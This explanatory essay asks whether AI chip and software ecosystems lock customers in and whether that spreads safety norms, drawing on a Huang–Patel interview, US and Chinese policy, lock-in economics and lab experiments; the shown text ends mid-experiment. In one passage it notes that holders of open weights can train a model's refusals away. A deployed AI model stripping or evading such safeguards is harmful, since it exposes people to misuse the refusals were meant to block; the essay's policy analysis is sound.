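# How sticky AI hardware and software ecosystems are, and whether lock-in decides which safety norms spread

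## The claim that chips and models carry rules with them

AI services run on specialised chips and the software that drives them, and American and Chinese companies design most of both. Since 2025 American officials and executives have argued that the country whose chips and models the world uses will also set the world's standards for AI. Legal scholars in China have argued something similar about Chinese models. If they are right, a government that restricts chip sales loses revenue and also influence over other countries' rules, including safety rules. If not, spreading safety rules is no reason to sell chips, though there may be other good reasons to do so.

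In the interview *Jensen Huang* (April 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel debated chip sales to China with the chief executive of Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips. Anthropic, an American AI laboratory, had just withheld its model Mythos from public release because it was so good at finding flaws in software. Patel argued that more American chips would help Chinese laboratories build such a model sooner. Huang replied that China already makes plenty of chips. He worried instead that developers in China who cannot buy from Nvidia will build for Huawei, the telecoms company that makes China's Ascend AI chips. Because Chinese models are open for anyone to use, he said, "their standards, their tech stack, will become superior to ours" as those models spread.

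Patel doubted that customers get stuck in this way. He said that Tesla and Apple had sold excellent cars and phones in China for years, yet Chinese makers of both are dominating. "We are not a car," Huang answered. He said that a driver can change brands overnight, but x86 and Arm, the two main sets of basic commands for general-purpose processors, are hard to replace because the work takes so much time and energy that most people don't want to do it.

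That answer addresses the Tesla but not the iPhone. An iPhone is a computer, and it has an ecosystem of software, tools, skills and suppliers, much as Nvidia's chips do. So the iPhone is the better example for Patel, though it proves less than he needed. It shows that a foreign product with a rich ecosystem did not stop Chinese rivals from growing alongside it, but not whether its owners find it easy to switch.

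Patel also pointed out that Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia's chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Huang called Anthropic "a unique instance, not a trend", said that such moves take a lot of work, and told Patel to think of buyers in the Global South and the Middle East, who would notice which chips ran the models best out of the box. The two men had different customers in mind, since a laboratory full of engineers can pay for adaptation work that a hospital cannot. But the hospital may not have to pay for it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, replied to the interview point by point in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. He expects that someone else will usually have done the adapting already, with AI making it easier.

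Huang and Patel hardly discussed safety rules. When Patel asked how building on American technology would keep a Chinese laboratory from launching cyberattacks with a strong model, Huang conceded that there was "no guarantee either way" and proposed talks between American and Chinese researchers to address misuse. Huang seems to have meant technical standards, such as which chips and software the world's models run best on, and other people have extended the claim to safety rules.

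### One request, from the application to the chip

An AI service rests on a set of layers that engineers call its stack. Suppose a nurse asks a hospital's application to summarise a discharge letter in Swahili. The application adds the hospital's instructions (use plain words, leave out the patient's name) and sends everything to a model. Serving software, such as vLLM or SGLang, receives the text, splits it into short pieces called tokens and schedules the work alongside other users' requests.

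The model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training. A framework such as PyTorch combines those numbers with the nurse's text in a long series of operations. Most of these multiply large tables of numbers; another, called attention, works out how relevant each token is to the others. Each operation needs a kernel, a small program that runs it efficiently on a particular chip. Nvidia's cuBLAS library contains kernels for multiplying tables, and its NCCL library moves data between chips when one is not enough. The lowest layer is the accelerator, a chip built for AI arithmetic, which runs the kernels and returns a score for every possible next token. The serving software picks a token, and the process repeats until the summary is complete.

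If the hospital replaces its Nvidia chips with Huawei's, the nurse's request stays the same, and so, in principle, do the application and the file of weights. But the hospital must replace CUDA, Nvidia's proprietary programming platform and libraries, with CANN, Huawei's counterpart. Someone must supply kernels that are correct and fast on the new chip, and the framework and serving software must support it. The hospital's switching cost is the money, time and lost performance that all this involves. Huang said that when Nvidia's engineers tune a customer's software, the model often runs 50 percent faster, and sometimes two or three times as fast. Those are a seller's figures for work on its own chips, but a customer who moves to a new chip without such help could plausibly lose as much performance.

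CUDA also has a network effect, meaning it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Huang explained that developers write for the chips most people own because their software will then run in more places, and every program they write gives the next buyer another reason to choose Nvidia.

Lock-in means that users stay with a product because the switching costs exceed what they would gain from a better rival. Economists have a formal theory of when switching costs and network effects lead to it. A customer who stays because the product is the best available is not locked in. Asked for proof that models are hard to move, Huang offered Nvidia's own success, but he also maintained that no platform gives better performance for its total cost. If that is true, customers would stay even if switching were free, so Nvidia's success is weak evidence that models are hard to move.

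The nurse's request also shows where safety measures sit. A model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is in its weights, and filters that block bad answers run in the application or next to the serving software. The accelerator plays no part in either, since it multiplies the same way whether or not the model refuses. A chip seller can therefore improve safety abroad only through something other than the chip's arithmetic, such as the terms of the sale.

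### The American and Chinese versions

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (July 2025) commits the government to exporting the "full AI technology stack", which includes hardware, models, software, applications and standards, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. The reasoning is that other countries want AI, and if the United States does not meet the demand, they will turn to its rivals and come to depend on them. The conclusion on the White House web page presenting the plan, *AI Action Plan*, is that "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". A customer can install a chip without adopting anyone's standards, but the plan and an order issued the same day partly address this by spreading standards through the export deals. Under the plan, the government will facilitate deals that meet security requirements and standards it approves. The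 order, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, makes model security measures part of every export package.

David Sacks, who was President Trump's special adviser on AI and crypto, made the case more often than anyone else in the administration, mostly in terms of sales. He wanted American technology "to become the standard", as MeriTalk's *Sacks Lays Out How US Can Win AI Race, Warns of Repercussions* reported in June 2025. He proposed to measure this by market share, and said that 80 percent of the world's computing power in five years would count as winning. On The Hugh Hewitt Show, a radio programme, he defended letting China have older Nvidia chips because, he said, several hundred thousand Chinese developers would otherwise start writing software for Huawei. In his best-known warning, a post quoted in AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is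 Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025), he wrote, "China is exporting Huawei chips + DeepSeek models to the Global South." DeepSeek is a Chinese laboratory that gives its models away. Sacks added that America would lose the race in large parts of the world unless it made its own stack just as easy to export.

Sacks was wrong about the chips at the time. AI Frontiers put Huawei's 2025 production at 805,000 Ascend chips, too few to meet China's own demand, and found that Huawei was not yet exporting them. A few months later, Huang spoke of "millions". But the bundle Sacks described had some basis. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) recounts that the "sovereign AI" system Malaysia announced in 2025 consisted of a DeepSeek model on Huawei chips. Under American pressure, the government withdrew the announcement within a day.

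By July 2026 Sacks was using the argument to oppose regulation at home. After Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI, took first place in a ranking of coding ability, Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported his response that if America restricts itself too much, other countries "won't play by our rules".

None of these statements explains how buying American products leads a buyer to adopt American safety rules. Lu and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Other AI Race*, come closest. They argue that building American standards into foreign data centres would give Washington "a seat at the table" when other governments write rules on data security, privacy and model safety, and that American companies could spread good practices such as safeguards against misuse. They recommend concentrating on cloud computing and models, partly because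 a supplier can cut off access to a cloud. They also expect customers to stay with their first supplier, because leaving an established cloud means paying for new infrastructure, new software and newly trained staff.

The Chinese version of the claim starts from free, open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, run and modify. *From Open-Source Code to Open Weights* (Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, June 2026) gives several reasons why Chinese laboratories release them, including to offset American restrictions on computing power and to get Chinese chips working with Chinese models sooner. It also argues, as translated in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), that countries that receive strong open models as a public good will "naturally accept the technical standards and governance norms that come with it". Zhang, a professor at a university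 of political science and law, calls this "using technology to carry rules" and considers it more durable and more persuasive than exporting rules by themselves. This is a scholar's argument for a policy, and the government documents that Cheung and Wang cite use blander language about helping developing countries build up their abilities in AI.

### Who profits

Huang wants to sell chips to China, where, by his own account, Nvidia has lost its once very large market share. Mowshowitz, who discloses that he owns Nvidia shares, thinks Huang's argument amounts to nothing more than this, because it matters little whose chips are used if the models and applications running on them are Chinese. The sales may even hurt American model developers. As AI Frontiers points out, they compete with foreign buyers for scarce chips, and those buyers can use the chips to train rival models. Huang, by contrast,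 complains that export controls sacrifice the chip business "for the benefit of one company", apparently Anthropic.

Chinese chipmakers and laboratories both gain from published weights. The chipmakers can tune their products to a popular model directly. Sharma describes how Alibaba gives away its Qwen models to draw customers into its cloud business, and how the licence for Kimi K3 obliges large hosting companies to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot, whose income from paid access has reportedly tripled since the release. In an interview cited by Cheung and Wang, a product director at Zhipu, another Chinese laboratory, said that Americans would not pay to use a Chinese company's servers, so openness was the only way into that market. Nvidia also profits from free Chinese models because so many people run them on its chips, and it was among more than 230 companies and organisations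 that warned Washington against broad restrictions on open models.

### Three links, and what would break them

People with a stake in this argument could still be right. It depends on three claims: that ecosystems are hard to leave, that open-weight models tie their users to particular chips, and that safety norms spread with the product. Any of these could be false even if the others are true. For example, a free model could spread its developer's view of what a model should refuse to people who aren't locked in at all, and a company could keep customers locked in for decades without changing any laws.

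If ecosystems are hard to leave, customers should stay even when a rival offers clearly better value. It would count against this if organisations without a leading laboratory's engineers moved large workloads in a few months with little loss, or routinely ran two suppliers' chips side by side. Sharma judges today's dependence on Chinese models to be shallow, because a ministry that can switch to an American model next quarter is not locked in. She worries about what may build up later, such as locally adapted models and engineers who know only one family of tools. She notes that Huawei has promised to train 300,000 people in Pakistan and 150,000 in sub-Saharan Africa.

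Huang's fear depends on a tie between models and chips, and that tie needs a mechanism. Sharma describes a possible one. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model that used an unusual number format, which it said it had designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers then had DeepSeek's next major model running on the day it came out, in the spring of 2026. But Sharma also reports that moving a Chinese model to American chips takes "days, not years". If that remains true, and the same weights cost about as much per answer on either country's chips, the tie does not exist, and DeepSeek's popularity can't be used to predict sales of Ascend chips. The tie may be just as weak in the other direction. By AI Frontiers' count, Chinese developers used American hardware to train 100 of 103 models they created in 2024, and this did not make the models any less Chinese. The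 same article contrasts this with 5G networks, where a country that buys Huawei's equipment also has to use Huawei's software.

"Safety norms" is too loose a term to test because it covers at least three things that could spread by different routes. One is safety practices, which are what a developer or host does to limit harm. For example, a developer can train a model to refuse some requests. Those refusals go wherever the weights go, though a customer who has the weights and enough hardware can train them away. Filters stay on the host's machines. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos while other companies repaired their software is also a safety practice, but it can't be passed on by downloading a model. The claim would be weaker if users routinely stripped the refusals out of downloaded models, or if hosts ran the same weights under quite different filters.

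An evaluation regime consists of the tests a model must undergo, the people who run them and the consequences of the results. The customer's government may have more influence over this regime than the supplier does. The White House has told CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points, so Chinese models are subject to American tests when they reach the United States. If the claim is right, countries will adopt the tests of whichever power sells them chips and models. Countries that buy from one power but copy another's tests, or write their own, would be evidence against the claim.

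Governance influence, the ability of a government or company to shape the AI rules and conduct of others, may depend on what the supplier can still withhold. Nobody can recall a downloaded model, but a supplier can close a cloud account or keep back the next release, and Chinese officials have discussed limits on the most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. If dependence is the source of such influence, heavy customers should give way more often than light ones. This explanation would be less likely if governments that rely on one supplier legislated as freely as others, or if a supplier's country got its way just as often where it sold little. Malaysia's retraction shows that Washington had influence there, but not whether that influence came from American chips or from the other things Malaysia wants from the United States.

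## What economic theory predicts about lock-in

Since the early 1980s, economists have built models of how a market settles on one product and stays with it. In these models, the two main causes are network effects, which draw new buyers towards the product with the most users, and switching costs, which discourage existing users from leaving. CUDA has both, but they weaken under different conditions. Rapid market growth, for example, brings in buyers who have no switching costs yet, though the network effect may be just as strong for them.

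### How a small lead becomes permanent

W. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) begins with an island where cars have just arrived and nobody minds which side of the road to drive on. At first people use both sides. Once one side happens to get far enough ahead, everyone else adopts it. Something as minor as a dog running into the road early on may have determined which side that was. After that, a small reward for switching sides would persuade almost nobody.

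Arthur turned this idea into a model of competing technologies, and the best-known version is Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. Two products, A and B, compete for buyers who come to the market one at a time. Half of the buyers prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Each buys once and keeps the product. The benefit a buyer gets depends on the buyer's own taste and on how many people have already chosen the same product. Here is an example with invented numbers:

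| | Benefit from A | Benefit from B |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer who prefers A | 10 + number of A users | 6 + number of B users |
| Buyer who prefers B | 6 + number of A users | 10 + number of B users |

Suppose A has seven users and B has four. A buyer who prefers B would get 13 from A and 14 from B, and so buys B. If A had nine users instead, the same buyer would get 15 from A and 14 from B, and so would buy A. Buyers who prefer A would choose it anyway, so everyone then buys A and its lead keeps growing. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* derives the general condition for lock-in, which is that the lead must exceed the strength of the buyer's taste divided by the value each extra user adds. Here the taste is worth 4 and each user adds 1, so the lead must exceed 4. At a lead of exactly 4 the buyer is indifferent, and if we assume that taste breaks the tie, the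 market locks in when one product is five users ahead.

Before that happens, the lead behaves like a running score of coin tosses, rising by one when the next buyer prefers A and falling by one when the next buyer prefers B. It is certain to reach one of the two limits eventually. With these numbers, that takes 25 buyers on average, and each product wins half the time. If the first three buyers all happen to prefer A, A's chance of taking the whole market rises to 80 percent, even though A is no better than B and no more popular among later buyers.

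In the model, the longer a government waits to change the outcome, the larger the discount it needs. When A is five users ahead, a discount of slightly more than 1 on B would win back the next buyer who prefers B. After another hundred sales, the discount would have to exceed 101. Arthur concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies do little once a market has locked in. He also warned that a government would struggle to keep two such products in balance, because a small subsidy achieves nothing and a large one can drive out the current leader.

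Lock-in doesn't happen if a product gets worse as more people use it. Hydroelectric power gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out, so it shares the market with other sources of electricity. Lock-in also doesn't happen if extra users stop adding value early enough. Suppose that in the example above only the first three users of each product add any value. Then no lead can outweigh a taste worth 4, and both products survive. Lock-in for AI chips therefore depends partly on whether the millionth CUDA programmer adds nearly as much value as the thousandth did, and we can't learn that from Arthur's model.

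In the example the two products are equally good, so buyers as a group lose little whichever wins. In another of Arthur's examples, they do lose. The first buyer gets a payoff of 10 from A and only 4 from B, but B improves faster as people adopt it and would overtake A after about thirty users. The first buyer sensibly picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second buyer, and so on. Nobody adopts B, even though a large group would have done better with it.

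Arthur simplified his model by leaving things out, many of which he listed himself. Nobody owns A or B, so nobody can cut their prices. Buyers can't wait, and later sales don't affect them, so they have no reason to think about what later buyers will do.

### Why typists kept QWERTY

The theory's most famous example comes from Paul David's *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). Christopher Sholes rearranged his typewriter's keys by trial and error so that its metal arms would jam less often, which led to the QWERTY layout. QWERTY's lead was still tiny at the start of the 1880s, when there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States. By the 1890s other makers had machines that avoided the jamming problem, some with the Ideal keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these machines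 began offering QWERTY too.

David's explanation has three parts. First, a keyboard is useful to an employer only if typists know it, so machines and skills have to match. Second, the more typists learn one layout, the cheaper it becomes for employers to use it, which encourages more typists to learn it. Third, typists could not easily retrain, but factories could change a machine's keys cheaply, so manufacturers adapted the machines to the typists. If the same logic holds for AI chips, rival chipmakers should focus on running code that programmers have already written, and should not expect many programmers to learn a new system.

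David also argued that the market had chosen the wrong keyboard, which turned out to be the weakest part of his case. August Dvorak had patented a different layout in the 1930s, and David cited wartime US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days.

### Expectations and hesitation

The buyers in Arthur's model look only at past sales, but real buyers also guess at future ones. A company choosing a chip wants to know whether there will still be software for it in five years. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro, 1985) models buyers who form such expectations and finds that the expectations can be self-fulfilling. If everyone expects product A to have the larger network, they will pay more for A, and then it does have the larger network, but the same could have happened with product B. A seller's reputation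 and announcements can therefore matter as much as its product. Huang's warning that the world may standardise on Huawei and Sacks's claim that America is winning could themselves affect the outcome.

Katz and Shapiro also asked when sellers would make their products compatible. Companies with small networks tend to want compatibility, while companies with large networks or strong reputations tend to resist it, even where it would benefit society as a whole. *Path Dependence* gives the example of railways, which benefit from using the same track gauge as connecting lines. A small railway benefits most because it gains access to everyone else's track. This difference in incentives would explain why Nvidia keeps CUDA proprietary and why its rivals like shared software.

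Users may stay on an old standard even when they would all prefer to move to a new one. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied this problem in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985). For example, two companies might each get a benefit of 10 from an old standard and 12 if both moved to a new one. A company that moved alone would get 6, and the one left behind would get 7. If each company knows all of this, both will move. The first moves because it can see that the second will then prefer 12 to 7 and follow.

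But suppose the first company is unsure how much the second likes the new standard, and puts the chance that it would follow at 60 percent. Moving is then worth 9.6 on average (0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 6), which is less than the 10 it already has, so it waits. If the second company reasons the same way, both stay on the old standard even though each would have followed the other. Farrell and Saloner called this excess inertia. They found that talking helps when both companies favour the move, but can make the inertia worse when their interests differ. In a later paper they showed that new users can also make the opposite mistake, rushing to a new product and stranding the people who have the old one.

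Governments that buy AI systems can talk to each other, and so can cloud companies. Excess inertia is probably a bigger problem for thousands of small software firms that each wait for someone else to support a new chip.

### When one user should leave

The decision is simpler for a user who doesn't depend on what others do. Such a user should leave when the discounted yearly gain exceeds the one-off cost of moving plus the discounted cost of upkeep. Discounting means counting later savings for less than immediate ones. In symbols, with a yearly gain *g*, a yearly upkeep cost *u*, a discount rate *r*, a one-off cost *C* and a horizon of *T* years, the user leaves if

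(*g* − *u*) × [1/(1+*r*) + 1/(1+*r*)² + … + 1/(1+*r*)^*T*] > *C*

Suppose the hospital from the previous section could save $200,000 a year by moving to another company's chips, but would have to spend $50,000 a year maintaining the adapted software. It expects to keep the chips for four years and discounts at 10 percent a year, so its net saving of $150,000 a year is worth about $475,000 today. The hospital should switch if the move costs $400,000, but not if it costs $500,000. If it expects to replace the chips after two years, the saving is worth only about $260,000, and it should not switch in either case. Short-lived hardware can therefore make users less likely to switch if they have to redo the work of moving for each new generation. If the adapted software carries over to the next generation, the hospital should also count savings beyond the life of the first chips.

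The same calculation shows how much a seller can overcharge a customer. If moving costs the hospital $400,000, its present supplier can charge up to about $176,000 a year more than the rival before the hospital gains by leaving. Rival sellers anticipate this, so they offer discounts to sign the hospital up in the first place. In the many such models that Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer reviewed in *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), customers often get a bargain early and a bad deal later. Early competition can be fierce enough to make up for the later overcharging, but they concluded that incompatible products more often soften competition and help established companies, and they favoured policies that encourage compatibility.

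Where there are also network effects, the yearly gain from switching depends on how many others switch. A user might save money on a new chip but lose more because fewer programmers write for it. A group can therefore get stuck even when every member follows the rule correctly.

### The case against lock-in

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) reviewed the evidence on typewriters and concluded that QWERTY is about as good as any alternative. It found serious flaws in the Navy's experiments, in which Dvorak was involved, and cited a later government trial that went against his keyboard. But the paper's historical argument would matter even without the typing trials. *Typing Errors* (1996), a version written for Reason magazine, noted that typewriter companies in the 1880s and 1890s sold mostly to offices that had no typists yet. New typists had to learn from scratch, so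 a company with a better layout had a chance to win them over. Manufacturers also ran placement services for typists well into the 1920s, so they could supply both the machine and the skill. Changing the keys on an old typewriter cost $5 in the 1930s, and although anyone can now reprogram a computer keyboard for free, few people do.

They also calculated the return implied by the Navy's figures, taken at face value. If retraining pays for itself in ten working days, it returns about 2,200 percent a year. At that rate, at least some employers with large typing pools would presumably retrain their typists.

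David had suggested that employers might not pay to retrain typists because a typist could take the new skill to another job. That risk matters for investments that take a long time to pay off, but it doesn't explain much here, because the employer would recover its money in ten days and few typists leave that quickly. Either employers passed up an enormous profit for decades or the ten-day figure was wrong, and the second seems far more likely. David's keyboard story is still a good illustration of how a standard can persist, but it is poor evidence that the standard was a costly mistake. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, still complain of misconceptions that many people took from David's article.

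*Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) divides path dependence, the influence of past choices on present outcomes, into three degrees. In the first degree, an early choice lasts but does no harm. A hospital might pick one of two equally good chips and keep buying it because its staff know it. In the second degree, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known that at the time. The hospital regrets its chip, but switching would now cost more than it would gain. In the third degree, people knew, or could have known, of a better option that was worth its full cost and failed to take it. Only this third degree, where the outcome is inefficient and could have been avoided, is a market failure.

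They argued that writers on lock-in tend to prove one of the milder kinds and then claim the worst one. They also set aside a common type of regret because it can't be tested. For example, electric cars might be superb by now if engineers had worked on them for a century instead of petrol cars, but nobody can know. The same problem applies to claims about the chips the world might have had if it had spent less effort on CUDA.

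Liebowitz and Margolis's main objection to Arthur was that his buyers are too passive. In one of his examples, B becomes the better product after thirty users. If each user's benefit depends on how many people eventually join, and everyone can see that many will, everyone can choose B from the start. If instead early users never enjoy the later benefits, nobody should want to go first with either product unless someone pays them to, which the technology's owner can do. Liebowitz and Margolis compared the owner to a landowner who offers cheap leases to the first firms in a new town and recovers the money from the firms that follow. They calculated that, with 100 users in prospect, A's owner could profitably spend up to 1,450 on attracting them, and B's owner considerably more. So the better product should win, unless its owner lacks money or foresight. Their example was VHS, which started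 two years after Betamax and overtook it.

This is a strong objection to the original model, but it has gaps. When buyers look ahead, everyone choosing B is a stable outcome, but so is everyone choosing A, because nobody wants to be the only user of B. Arthur argued in a 1989 article that rational expectations about other people's choices can make lock-in worse. Ownership also helps the better product only if that product has an owner. Katz and Shapiro found in a 1986 paper that when only one of two technologies has a sponsor willing to invest in it, that technology may win even if it is inferior. Among AI chips, both sides have sponsors. Nvidia has profits to invest, and Huawei's plans to train hundreds of thousands of people in Pakistan and Africa look a lot like a landowner's cheap leases.

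### The replies, and what they concede

Arthur told Liebowitz and Margolis by letter that in his example each buyer's benefit depends only on how many people bought earlier. They answered that B then becomes the better choice only after fifty users, not thirty, as he had written. His logic still holds, but all the buyers should then prefer to wait. He had ruled this out by assuming that each buyer's old equipment wears out and forces a choice. That is reasonable for a hospital whose servers have failed, but less so for a government deciding whether to build its first data centre this year or next. Arthur's general view did not change. The Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur* summarises it as the claim that the winner need not be the best and may owe its position partly to chance.

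David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, objected to the three degrees. He and Arthur had used "lock-in" to mean only that a system has entered a state, good or bad, that it will not leave without an outside shock. He argued that the worst category is almost empty by definition, because sensible people would already have left if the gain exceeded the cost of negotiation and disruption. The interesting losses, in his view, are the costs of repair that people might have avoided by choosing differently at the start. He gave the Year 2000 software bug as an example. Companies spent huge sums fixing their programs and counted the work as useful investment, though programs and data formats they had passed over might well have been trivial to modify.

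This reply is only partly fair, because Liebowitz and Margolis did include improvements that people could have made in the past. But David was right that if a definition subtracts every cost of escaping a bad situation, most bad situations will look efficient.

The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists hadn't adopted a better keyboard if one existed. David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, called such tests circular because they assume that markets correct their own failures, then treat the absence of a correction as proof that nothing failed. What is profitable for one company, given the history it inherits, may differ from what would have been best for everyone. David also questioned the burden of proof, asking why the sceptics shouldn't have to show that the losses are small.

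Most of this debate is about whether lock-in is inefficient, which matters for antitrust law but not for the claim about AI exports. If customers keep buying American chips because switching is expensive, American influence lasts just as long whether or not the result is efficient. Liebowitz and Margolis accepted that early choices can have lasting effects. Their claim that a clear enough advantage usually overcomes an early lead should worry American officials more. If they are right, a supplier keeps its customers only while its products stay close to the best available.

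### What makes lock-in weaker

Four things can loosen lock-in, and each of them changes a particular number in the models above.

A converter lets users of one product get some of the benefit of the other's network. In Arthur's model, suppose a converter gives every buyer half the value of the rival product's users. The lead needed for lock-in then rises from more than 4 to more than 8, and the average number of buyers before lock-in rises from 25 to 81. If the converter gives nine-tenths of the value, the lead must exceed 40, and lock-in takes 1,681 buyers on average. With a perfect converter, the market never locks in. For AI chips, a converter would be software that runs the same model on different companies' hardware, and the cost of moving CUDA code shows how far today's tools are from perfect. In a 1992 paper, Farrell and Saloner showed that converters can leave users worse off by removing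 the pressure to agree on one standard, and that a dominant company may deliberately make conversion expensive.

A user that multihomes, meaning it uses two or more rival platforms at once, has already paid most of the one-off cost of moving between them. Anthropic, which runs its models on three companies' chips, can shift work between them when prices change. A believable threat to leave can be enough to bring a supplier's price down, even if the user stays. But Anthropic still has to maintain several versions of its software, so multihoming makes sense only when the savings and stronger bargaining position outweigh the extra upkeep.

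Large buyers gain more from moving because much of the cost is fixed. Suppose adapting software to a new chip costs $20 million regardless of how many chips the customer buys, and the new chip cuts computing bills by 10 percent. A laboratory that spends $1 billion a year on computing would recover the cost in under three months, but a start-up that spends $1 million a year would need 200 years. McCloskey's question about the insurance company relied on the same reasoning, which applies better to software than to typing because a company can lose a retrained typist to a competitor but keeps its adapted code. If the laboratory or the chipmaker then publishes the code, the start-up can move for very little. A few large customers might in this way free many small ones from lock-in, as Mowshowitz expects with AI models.

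Fast growth is the least reliable of the four. If the number of users doubles every year, half of all users at the end of the year are new and have no switching costs. Farrell and Klemperer also describe how an established company may prefer to keep prices high for its existing customers and leave the new ones to a rival. But new buyers still care about the size of the network, so growth does little to weaken a network effect. In Arthur's model, each new buyer after lock-in adds to the winner's lead. Much of the growth in computing may also come from existing customers, and a cloud company that doubles its number of chips still has the switching costs of its old code.

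A change in technology can also undo lock-in from outside. David's example was microwave transmission, which in the 1950s began to undermine the regulations that had protected America's telephone monopoly. AI systems that write software could similarly weaken lock-in to particular chips, because they reduce *C*, the one-off cost of moving, for everyone at once.

### What the models leave open

These models prove that lock-in can happen, but not how often it does or how large a price difference it can withstand. David wrote in 1985 that how much of the world works this way was an open empirical question, and Liebowitz and Margolis came to the same view of the theory ten years later. Applying Arthur's model to AI chips would require knowing how much an additional CUDA user benefits the others. Applying the rule for a single user would require knowing how much work moving would take, which could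 be a week of an engineer's time or several years' work for a whole department.

None of the economic models implies that a locked-in user adopts the supplier's rules. Their buyers care about price, quality and the number of other users, and nobody in them asks anyone to test an AI model for dangerous abilities. The closest case is the hospital's supplier, which could overcharge by $176,000 a year. It could in principle overcharge by less and insist on safety filters that cost the hospital $100,000 a year to run. But it would then be giving up income, and a company may not want to do this unless its government makes it.

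Safety rules can also spread without a supplier. In Arthur's first example, drivers on an island adopt one side of the road because other drivers have, whatever make of car they own. A shared test for AI models might spread for the same reason, if developers would rather pass one test that many countries accept than a different test in each country.

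## Laboratory experiments and measured switching costs

Economists have tested the theory of lock-in mainly in two ways. Some pay volunteers to choose between invented products, so the experimenter knows which product is better. Others study what companies and government offices bought. Real computer buyers stuck with their suppliers more than volunteers did in most of the experiments, and the reasons for this difference matter for AI chips.

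### Four people and two platforms

The best-known experiment is Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan's *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009). According to a summary by Hossain's university, HKUST (2010), 80 people took part in groups of four, and each market lasted 15 periods. In the first five periods, only one platform was open, usually the worse one. In the other ten, everyone chose a platform again each period. Across 60 such markets, every group ended up together on one platform, never the worse one.

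Heggedal and Helland (2014) reprinted and reused the payoffs in *Platform Selection in the Lab*. Each group represented two buyers and two sellers choosing where to trade. In one version, after fees, each person earned 9 points a period if all four chose the better platform and 7 if all four chose the worse one. A person who moved to the better platform alone earned 1.

A group could therefore get stuck, because nobody gained by moving alone. But a person whose attempt failed lost only 6 points and could move back in the next period. If the others followed, the mover would earn 2 extra points in every remaining period, or 18 points with nine periods left. An early attempt was worth making if it had more than a one-in-three chance of working.

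Hossain and Morgan also tested conditions meant to help the worse platform. When the better platform arrived second and charged the higher fee, it took four periods to reach 90 percent of users. When the worse platform arrived second, it drew some users away, but only for two periods. They concluded that the danger of QWERTY-like outcomes lies "more in the minds of theorists than in the reality of the marketplace".

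Bozzo (2009), on an economics blog, objected that the experiment did not test Arthur's theory, in which every past adopter adds to a product's value. In the experiment, only the current positions of four people counted, and the same four were always present, so early luck could not build into a lead. An extra user of one's own type even lowered one's payoff. Bozzo compared this to a world where a graphic designer benefits when accountants buy Macs, but not when other graphic designers do. CUDA programmers benefit from each other's code, so the experiment left out much of what makes CUDA valuable. Bozzo went too far in suggesting that the result was unsurprising, since the payoffs did allow a group to get stuck. But he was right that an experiment with four people over ten periods can show little about a lead that has grown for years.

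### When groups fail to coordinate

Heggedal and Helland repeated the experiment with 108 students in Norway. They got the same result with the original payoffs. In the last market each group played, people chose the better platform 97 percent of the time.

Heggedal and Helland then changed a single payoff. If one seller left the worse platform and both buyers stayed, the remaining seller now earned 19 points instead of 8. In theory the change shouldn't matter, because this arrangement can't last when the seller who left earns only 1 point and would want to come back. Yet the better platform's share fell to 36 percent. People seem to have repeated choices that had recently earned them many points, even though those choices couldn't keep doing so once the others reacted. A software company might similarly stay on an old platform because it has few competitors there.

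These groups weren't locked in. With the changed payoffs, 27 percent of people switched platforms from one period to the next, compared with 4 percent under the original payoffs, and they rarely settled on a platform. But opening first still gave a platform an advantage. With the changed payoffs, people chose the better platform 51 percent of the time when it opened first and 24 percent when the worse one did. With the original payoffs, the figures were 99 and 93 percent. Each comparison involves only eight or ten markets, but a statistical analysis of all the choices also found that opening the worse platform first lowered the better one's share, by about 10 percentage points.

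The platforms in these experiments differed mainly in quality. Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011) found in *Competing Matchmakers* that such markets tend to tip to the more efficient platform, but that two platforms can coexist when each suits different users. AI chips may be closer to platforms that suit different users if one chip is good for training models and another is cheaper for running them.

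Moving to a new chip is also harder to undo than moving in the laboratory, but Heggedal, Helland and Joslin (2016), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go*, made the move permanent to test Farrell and Saloner's model, in which each company waits for the other. Participants played in pairs, and each privately drew a number from 0 to 10 that showed how much they valued the new platform. Someone who drew an 8 would earn 7 if both stayed and 10 if both moved. Someone with the same draw who moved alone would earn 8 in one version and 4 in the other.

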